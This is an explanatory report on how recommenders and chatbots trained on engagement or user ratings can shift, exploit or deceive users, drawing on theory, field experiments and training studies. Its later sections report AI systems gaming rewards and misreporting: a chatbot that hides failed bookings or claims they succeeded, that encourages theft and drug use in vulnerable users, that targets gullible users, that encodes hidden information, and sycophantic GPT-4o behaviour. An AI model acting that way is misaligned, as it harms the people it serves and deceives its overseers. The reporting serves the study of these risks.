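R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

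where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the first step, θ₁ at the second, and so on.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy that always does nothing, written π_noop:

- The **natural reward evolution** is the probability distribution over the sequence θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} under π_noop.
- A policy π **influences** the reward if P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).
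- An objective creates an **influence incentive** if every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward.

This definition gives different results for several of the hard cases for user tampering. There is an influence incentive if the only optimal policy makes readers more extreme as a side effect. When a harmless policy and a manipulative one are both optimal, there is no influence incentive, because not every optimal policy influences the user.

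The comparison with doing nothing is the weak point, because a news feed has to show something. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. With a different baseline, such as a random selection of posts, the same policy could count as influence.

### When influence repays its cost

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one has a reward of −100, while doing nothing has a reward of 10. But a single exposure turns him into a believer. While he believes, showing him another conspiracy theory has a reward of 100 and doing nothing has a reward of −100. If the system does nothing for one step, Bob returns to his original views.

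| Planning horizon | Total reward for always doing nothing | Total reward for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the best policy leaves Bob alone. With three or more, the best policy is to turn him into a believer and keep him one. With an unlimited horizon, the same policy is best for any discount factor above 0.55. The pricing planner similarly gave up some revenue at first to raise customers' anchor, but here the system changes how Bob evaluates what he sees.

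Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. It covers decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in which nothing happens by chance and the person has only two possible cognitive states, A and B. The person starts in A, moves to B only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and never moves back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step, in the long run, from following policy π when the process starts in state s and the person in cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

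r̄(π, s′, B) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, A) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never move the person to B. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares a one-off loss of reward with a recurring gain. Getting the person to B takes a fixed number of steps, so it loses at most a fixed amount C compared with the best policy that leaves the person in A. After that, influence gains more than ε per step on average. The total gain grows with the horizon while the loss stays the same, so influence yields more total reward after roughly C/ε further steps. For Bob, the loss is 110 and the gain is 90 per step, so two further steps are enough. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he can return to his original views, but the arithmetic is the same.

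The condition is easy to meet. A recommender rewarded for clicks meets it if people in B click even slightly more often than people in A. But the theorem puts no upper limit on how far ahead the learner must plan. If changing a reader loses 10 clicks and then gains one extra click in every hundred visits, the recommender needs about 1,000 visits to make up the loss, and by then many readers will have left or changed their minds again. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between good and bad influence, so the serial could satisfy the same condition as Bob's conspiracy theories.

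### Clickbait at a horizon of one

With clickbait, the shorter horizon is worse. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site clicks on 10% of honest headlines and 14% of exaggerated ones. An exaggerated headline disillusions the reader, who at the next visit clicks on an honest headline only 2% of the time and on an exaggerated one 1% of the time. An honest headline then restores the reader's trust.

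A myopic learner shows a trusting reader the exaggerated headline because its click rate is 14%, compared with 10% for the honest one. It then has to show an honest headline to a disillusioned reader, so it averages 8% per visit, less than the 10% it would get from honest headlines alone. With a horizon of two visits, an honest headline followed by an exaggerated one gets 24 clicks per hundred readers, and the reverse order gets only 16, so the learner begins with the honest headline. If it replans at every visit, it keeps postponing the exaggerated headline to the next visit and never shows it. If it has a fixed end date, it will show the exaggerated headline at the last visit, because losing the reader's trust can no longer reduce later clicks.

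Carroll and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue against relying on myopia, and note that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. If showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing, showing honest headlines is not influence under their definition, although it could count as user tampering.

### What a shorter or longer horizon prevents

The learner's horizon affects its influence on users in three ways. It limits which kinds of influence are possible, because a learner with a horizon of two steps can't carry out a plan that takes three. It determines whether the learner has time to regain the reward it gives up to influence the user. It also determines whether the learner considers later losses of reward that the influence causes.

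One of Carroll and colleagues' numerical examples combines all three. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Changing the user takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. The next step earns 9, and the reward then falls by 1 per step, eventually becoming negative. The learner has to continue whichever course it starts. With a horizon of one step, it can't change the user. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but this earns less than doing nothing. Changing the user is the best plan for horizons of six to 15 steps, but from 16 steps onwards the later losses make doing nothing better again. In another, deliberately contrived example, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

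Shortening the horizon therefore prevents a learner from finding ways to influence users that are rewarded only after several visits, provided that the number it predicts and the process that selects between versions are also short-term. It does not prevent clickbait or exploiting a default or a frame within a single visit. It also rules out beneficial long-term plans, such as showing the serial.

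Farquhar and colleagues try to recover some of those plans by adding a second reward to a myopic learner. An overseer judges in advance how useful each action will be later, and the learner receives this approval immediately. In one test, a program on a grid should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. With accurate approval, a program with a horizon of one step did the task as intended, while programs with long enough horizons learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the program needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera.

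The protection depends on basing approval on a prediction rather than on observed results. In another test, a language model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, even though revealing it would have helped the model make more profitable decisions. When approval depended on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from these summaries, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through their tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of the grid experiment, describes a spectrum that ends in ordinary reinforcement learning, along which the protection may weaken as approval depends more on results. Pinterest's training signals, which record what people did after a recommendation, are near that end. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend their method for current systems, and say it cannot stop a learner from winning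 approval in a single step, for instance by flattering the person who gives it.

Lengthening the planning horizon discourages influence whose harm eventually lowers the reward, such as clickbait, which disillusioned readers stop clicking. But it also gives slower kinds of influence time to increase the reward, so a company that lengthens the horizon to reduce clickbait may find that its recommender has started to encourage compulsive use. No horizon is long enough to correct a harm that never reduces engagement. For example, Bob would have objected beforehand to what the system did to him, but he keeps clicking now that he is a believer.

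## What has been measured about preference shift in recommender systems

Companies' own tests show that people click, watch and return more when a recommender optimizes for longer-term results, but the tests don't show whether those people's preferences changed. Several large experiments, most led by academics, come closer to measuring this because they also included surveys of users' attitudes, and they found small effects or none.

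### What would count as a preference shift

A preference shift is a change over time in what a user wants. Researchers cannot observe wants directly, so they need to define a shift in terms of choices. One workable definition uses an experiment in which a researcher randomly assigns two groups of users to different recommenders. Some time after both groups have stopped using them, the researcher offers everyone the same options, with the same descriptions and information. If the groups still choose differently on average, the recommenders have shifted preferences.

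The definition needs all these conditions because choices can change for other reasons:

| What has changed | Example | How to tell it from a preference shift |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one's own tastes | A listener tries jazz for the first time and likes it. | Let both groups try jazz before the test. |
| Beliefs | A reader opposes a tax after learning what it would cost. | Give both groups the same facts. |
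| Habit | A commuter opens the same app every morning without thinking. | Test people away from their usual cues. |
| Satiation | A viewer is tired of cooking videos after watching them all week. | Wait, then test again. |
| The menu | A reader follows new accounts and so sees more of their posts. | Offer both groups the same options. |

Learning one's own tastes is probably the hardest of these to separate from a preference shift. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin model it in *How do you know you won't like it* (2026). In their model, the enjoyment a person gets from an experience is

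u = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts of each good in the experience, the β's are how much the person really likes each good, and α is a known baseline. The β's never change, but the person doesn't know them and has to estimate them from past experience.

Suppose a listener has heard jazz and film music only together, in mixed playlists that give 6 units of enjoyment above the baseline. The listener can't tell how much each contributes, so credits each with 3. Then a playlist with the same amount of jazz and no film music gives 5. The listener now credits jazz with 5 and film music with 1, and stops choosing film music without having heard any more of it. A record of these choices would look like a change of taste, although the listener's tastes were 5 and 1 all along. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider can slow this learning by bundling goods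 that people already consume together, or speed it up by breaking up the usual combinations. A recommender could therefore influence people's choices for a long time without changing their tastes.

An experiment on preference shift has to assign feeds at random, because people who choose different feeds already differ. It has to measure the outcome away from the platform, where the feed can't supply the options or set the mood, and follow up weeks or months after the exposure ends to rule out satiation and moods, which fade. None of the large experiments below meets all three requirements. Most also measure political attitudes, such as views on a war, which mix what people believe with what they want. Evans and Kasirzadeh's variable θ includes opinions, so the results bear more directly on user tampering than on preference shift in the strict sense.

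### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 American presidential election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. The study included 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, from October to December, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a summary by Princeton SPIA, Guess's own school. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But their political knowledge did not change significantly, and neither did their *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

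A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. Polarisation again did not detectably change, but these people knew less about the news.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed some of their 23,377 participants fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. For three months around the same election, these sources made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of the eight attitudes the researchers had selected in advance changed measurably, and the results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile.

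Participants were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see. Their taste for such posts may have stayed the same while they were shown fewer, or the algorithm may have kept the most appealing ones. Staff at Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on all three studies, but the company could not block the results.

An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss effects the algorithm had before the experiment began. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested switching the algorithm on as well as off, in the summer of 2023. X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic one at the start. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 active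 American users completed the final survey.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than people who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

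Much of this effect may come from a change in what people were shown. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues argue that people keep following such accounts after leaving the algorithm, which would help explain why switching it off had no effect.

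However, no participant was assigned to switch the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off were already using it before the study, and they may differ from those who had chosen the chronological feed. For instance, 56% had a college education, compared with 63% of the chronological users. The researchers checked that recorded differences like this one did not explain the result, but could not check for unrecorded ones, such as a desire to control what one sees. Participants also took the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so their answers may reflect a reaction to that week's posts rather than a lasting change of opinion.

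### Changing which posts come first

Other researchers have kept the algorithmic feed and changed its order. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension sent the posts in their feeds to a language model, which picked out those expressing several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

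The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Short surveys inside the feed found similar changes in warmth and found that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder. The final survey found no significant effect on emotions, so the anger and sadness probably faded quickly, which the in-feed surveys alone would not have shown. The answer slider in the in-feed surveys had no default setting and displayed no number, to prevent anchoring. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge another risk, that people questioned so soon after seeing the posts might guess the purpose of the study and answer accordingly.

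*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the 2024 election. Some moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and one of these also moved down toxic posts. Others added news from reliable sources or replaced political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties or challenge stereotypes about them. On average, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations across 9,386 participants. The gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side.

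Two of the five rankings had a significant effect on polarisation by themselves: the one that added news (0.044 s.d.) and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042 s.d.). Seven of the study's ten main outcomes did not change significantly, including well-being, knowledge of the news, and support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The last survey, with 3,739 responses, took place before the experiment ended, so it doesn't show whether the reduction in polarisation lasted after the new rankings stopped.

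An effect of 0.027 s.d. is tiny and would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. But Nyhan and colleagues calculate that their experiment could have detected a change in affective polarisation of 0.019 s.d., so sample size alone doesn't explain why they found none. A better explanation may be that the hostility of posts matters more than who writes them. Showing people less from like-minded sources lowered uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what they saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the posts they targeted.

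### An evening of slanted videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, continuing for up to five videos. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the side of the video just watched and one from the other.

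Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted recommender lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised it by 6 points for liberals. But someone picking at random would also have watched about 12 points more from the initial video's side, because more of those videos were on offer. These results are therefore not evidence that people had come to want more partisan videos.

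Surveys taken immediately afterwards showed few changes in attitudes. In one of the three experiments, the slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. The recommender's other effects on policy attitudes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The side taken by the first video did affect moderates' opinions, so the surveys were sensitive enough to detect persuasion. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos to test whether recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole". Liu and colleagues found only minimal changes in attitudes across the four experiments.

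The average session lasted 23 minutes, so these results are weak evidence about people who watch partisan videos every evening for years. Haroon and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, ran a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. They nudged the recommender towards balanced news, and people watched more of it, but the researchers again detected no effect on their attitudes.

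### Engagement without preference

In an audit of Twitter (now X), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one and asked users about the posts. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them. This suggests that the algorithm had not gradually made users want whatever it selected, at least in politics, because long-standing users should then have been fairly happy with its selections.

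This pattern resembles bias exploitation more than preference shift, since the posts get a response from people who say they don't want them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the audit didn't track the same users' preferences over time. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, they found less anger and hostility, but also signs that people would see more posts they already agreed with.

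Evidence about tastes outside politics is more limited. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which a film recommender offered people a narrower range of films over time, and those who took the recommendations had a positive experience. These results could reflect a change in the films on offer, a better match to existing tastes or a change in taste. The laboratory experiments on displayed ratings did use random assignment, but they only measured shifts in people's judgements within a single session.

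### What the experiments show about reinforcement learning

All the field experiments compare ranking rules, but none compares a learner that plans ahead with a myopic one, or records why an algorithm chose a particular post. X's algorithm might promote activists because people who follow them stay active for months, or because their posts get more likes immediately. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed, which is what a myopic system that predicts likes would produce. X had published its source code a few months before the experiment, but source code can show what a model is designed to predict, not what a trained model has learned about its users.

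The experiments are more informative about the two causal links that user tampering depends on, from posts to opinions and from opinions to later clicks. The changes that Piccardi and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues measured are evidence that posts affect opinions, at least for a while. For the second link, Stray and colleagues cite related experiments in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising content. A learner could in principle exploit these links, but the experiments don't show that any deployed system does.

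The small size of the effects gives users some protection, but a platform with enough users could still detect them. In a simple comparison of two groups, researchers would need about 21,500 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 s.d. If the resulting change in clicks were only a tenth as large, they would need about 2.15 million in each. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so it could easily run such a test. A reinforcement learner has a harder task than a company comparing two product versions, because it must trace a small rise in clicks back to particular posts among the thousands a user saw months earlier. Selecting between product versions by their total results may therefore find these effects sooner than the learner does.

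Companies' published reports, including those on the bandits and long-horizon recommenders described earlier, don't settle the matter either, because they concern engagement and retention. Facebook's engineers have also described using a neural-network version of Q-learning to adjust notifications, although it is unclear whether a bandit would have done just as well. Lankireddy and colleagues conclude from their review that algorithms that learn how preferences change make better recommendations, but that the effect of those recommendations on preferences remains unclear.

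Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 articles and noted that platforms routinely run their own controlled tests but restrict outsiders' access to the results. Some of this internal research has changed products. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, Facebook reduced the weight of comments and shares in its ranking after its studies linked engagement incentives to bullying reports and to views of misinformation and violent content.

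Even clear evidence of a lasting preference shift wouldn't show that a recommender had planned it. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a contextual bandit that treats its users' preferences as fixed, although they gradually shift towards whatever it recommends. In their model, this bandit can polarise those preferences when it explores less.

### Resilient users or short experiments

This evidence may mean that people's political attitudes are hard to change. Cutting like-minded posts by a third for three months made no measurable difference, and neither did replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed. Nyhan and colleagues point out that political content makes up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and that people also get information from friends, television and elsewhere. People also bring their own preferences to a feed. In every condition of the experiments by Liu and colleagues,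 liberals and conservatives watched more videos from their own side than they would have by choosing at random.

The other reading is that the experiments missed the changes that matter because they were too short and treated people too much as isolated individuals. Many participants had used these platforms for years, so a null result from switching something off may mean only that its effect had already happened. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't capture earlier use or cumulative effects over years, though they found no difference between newer and longer-term Facebook users. For ethical reasons, they only reduced exposure to like-minded content, and increasing it might have had a larger effect. Opinions on current issues may also change faster than deeper loyalties. In its summary of the experiment on X, the University of St.Gallen says that political identities may need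 much longer than several weeks to shift.

Small effects matter more if they accumulate. If a feed changed attitudes by 0.027 s.d. every six months and nothing reversed it, the total after ten years would be 0.54 s.d., a large effect. Stray and colleagues think their six-month effect had probably stopped growing, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. It was also no larger than the effect Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, though the two experiments changed different things.

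Collective effects are harder to rule out. Pappalardo and colleagues explain that an experiment can't fully isolate its control group, because those users also respond to what treated users do. If a calmer feed leads someone to post fewer angry comments, their friends in the control group see fewer of them too, and the difference between the groups shrinks even though both have changed. Journalists and politicians also had no reason to write differently when only a few thousand people saw a re-ranked feed, but they might if a whole platform changed its ranking. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to make their rankings work better at full scale, but their experiment could not measure either.

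On present evidence, resilience better explains what happens to individual users' political attitudes over a few months. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about new users, whole communities or people who have used a feed for ten years, and almost none about tastes in music, shopping or entertainment.

### Experiments that could decide the question

Researchers could test for accumulation by assigning feeds at random when people first join a platform and surveying them for several years. If people are resilient, the difference between the groups should level off early. To measure collective effects, researchers could give everyone in a town or group of friends the same ranking and vary the ranking between towns or groups. If influence travels mainly through friends, the difference between towns should be larger than the difference between individuals in an experiment that assigns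 rankings person by person. Measuring changes in what politicians and journalists write would require even larger units, such as whole countries.

Neither design would show whether planning matters. To test this, a platform would have to randomly give some new users a myopic recommender and others the same recommender with a long horizon. After a year, it could move everyone to one common recommender and reset the accounts they follow. If the long-horizon group's extra clicks disappeared at once, they had come from a better selection of posts, but if they continued, the users had changed. Tests with the same options and facts could then help separate new tastes from new beliefs, and repeating them some months later would show whether the change lasted.

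Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments that their participants saw, along with 84 million likes, shares and other reactions. Comparing how treated and control users responded to similar posts over the months could show whether their interests diverged. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, an article by the project's team, says that much of this analysis remains to be done. It also announces GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for the social network Bluesky and related apps, which will let users choose or create their own feeds. Outside researchers could use such a system to set the planning horizon themselves, but they would have to decide whether it is ethical to give volunteers a feed that might change what they want.

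## Language models trained on their users' ratings

Outsiders can't retrain a platform's recommender to find out what it learns about its users, but they can come much closer with chatbots, because a small research team can train a language model and read what it writes. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people helpfully. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with their replies. A thumbs-up expresses a judgement, but users usually give it soon after reading the reply, when they often know only what it has told them.

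### From thumbs to a training signal

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots are usually trained. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's replies, train a second model (a *preference model*) to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward when training the chatbot. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The judgements typically come from paid annotators, who read two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.

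Users mostly give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one reply at a time, so the developer has no pair of replies to compare. *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO) is a training method that works with these unpaired labels. It is named after the two psychologists whose theory of gains and losses it borrows from. KTO makes replies labeled good more probable and those labeled bad less probable.

*Gameable feedback* means user ratings that a chatbot can raise by harmful means such as flattery, omission or deceit. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect real people to give such feedback. Users like to have their opinions confirmed, they rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and they can't see everything the chatbot does, such as whether a booking went through. A few may also reward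 harmful replies on purpose. Williams and colleagues avoid calling the model's behavior "tampering" because it takes advantage of flaws in how people rate replies and doesn't change what they value. This makes the behavior closer to bias exploitation than to preference shift.

### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would discover such means by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their test conversations. They then repeated these steps until the ratings stopped rising:

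1. The current model talks with simulated users, each with a different opening message.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by probability, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9 give 8.4.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO updates the model on these two groups.

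The conversations took place in four settings, and the simulated users rewarded something different in each.

| Setting | What raises the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| Booking: a user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had failed |
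| Advice: a user is unsure about trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics: a user's question reveals a political view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked if it was all right to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. In the booking setting, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

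KTO finds such tactics only through random variation among the model's replies, and the original model almost never wrote anything this bad. Williams and colleagues suggest that small differences were enough at first. A reply that mentions one risk fewer than usual gets a slightly better rating, the next version of the model writes more replies like it, and the process repeats. Models from another family, Gemma-2, also became much more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

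All these conversations lasted one or two turns, so the model did not need to plan over weeks. As with clickbait, a short horizon did not prevent harm, because harmful replies raised the rating almost at once.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. This is unrealistic for therapy, because many real people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement they knew was bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement, while users described as independent rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could read each user's profile, much as a commercial chatbot can draw on its memory of earlier conversations.

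Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice.

Reward favours giving harmful replies only to gameable users, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 2 points and lowers anyone else's by 2. Giving harmful replies to everybody would change the average rating by 0.02 × 2 − 0.98 × 2 = −1.92. Giving them only to the gameable users would raise it by 0.04. The selective policy is therefore best however few gameable users there are, as long as the model can recognise them. A gain of 0.04 is also easy to overlook in a company's statistics.

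The model could also learn to target gameable users from a trait unrelated to gullibility. In one variation, half the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned from descriptions of character. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.

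In another variation, the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It targeted gameable users less precisely here, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with them and in 20% of conversations with users who would have preferred good advice.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice, even recommendations to take drugs, as being for the user's own good, and it sometimes explicitly planned to deceive the user for that purpose. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies, so it doesn't establish whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

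### Safety data, filters and standard tests

A developer would probably try to prevent this, and Williams and colleagues tested two obvious methods. The first was to mix examples of safe and unsafe replies from two public collections into each round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data.

In their other method, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the conversations and removed harmful ones before each update. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm with a strict threshold, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

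In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all. The judge could see the failed tool call and had explicit instructions that hiding an error was deceptive, yet it still let much of this steering through. Users would discover a false confirmation when they reached the airport, but they may never find out that the tool failed if they decide not to book.

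The judge did better in the therapy and political settings, where most of the conversations it let through were acceptable. But the model trained on those conversations still gave harmful replies, apparently because it had learned to do so from the borderline cases.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior. Two of the tests that Williams and colleagues used measure *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and a third measures toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of therapy users had been gameable, their scores did not differ at all, since nothing in the tests resembled the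 cues that set off the harmful replies. Mixing in safety data even improved the scores of models that were still harmful with vulnerable users.

### What a simulation can establish

Williams and colleagues specified how their users would react, so the experiments can't show how many real people reward harmful replies. Some details are also artificial. The booking tool always fails, and users in the advice setting enjoy whatever harmful thing they try. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation of a political feed had the same limitation, because they built polarisation into its users. The later experiments add the finding that a general-purpose chatbot, already trained to be safe, can find the weakness in its users' ratings from ordinary conversation.

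The models were small compared with commercial chatbots, even those of 2024. A larger model might recognise vulnerable users from subtler cues, but its safety training might also be harder to undo, and the experiments don't show which effect would matter more. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase much compared with one or two steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about slower forms of influence.

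The experiment did not use real users, because that would have meant repeatedly deploying a model that might encourage addiction. Evidence about people has to come from lower-stakes tasks and from what companies disclose.

### Human evaluators and a disputed result

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the answers were right, allowing three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

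Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved more of their answers. One version of the reading task used a preference model made for the task, and the other used a preference model based on general ratings of chatbots.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
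| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first version of the reading task, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. The model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong choice. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and still passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

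Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The result had looked like direct evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and Williams and colleagues had cited it as support for their own results. In the reading task, the preference model never saw the passage, so it could reward plausibility but not correctness. The model being trained usually saw too little of the passage to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim.

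They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and one of them, Micah Carroll, also co-led the work with simulated users. The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers, but persuasion was almost the only way to earn reward there, and developers try to avoid training a model under such conditions. The programming result is also limited as evidence about ratings, because the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests of each program, which the researchers chose as a stand-in for human judgement.

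### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one commercial case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

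OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable replies.

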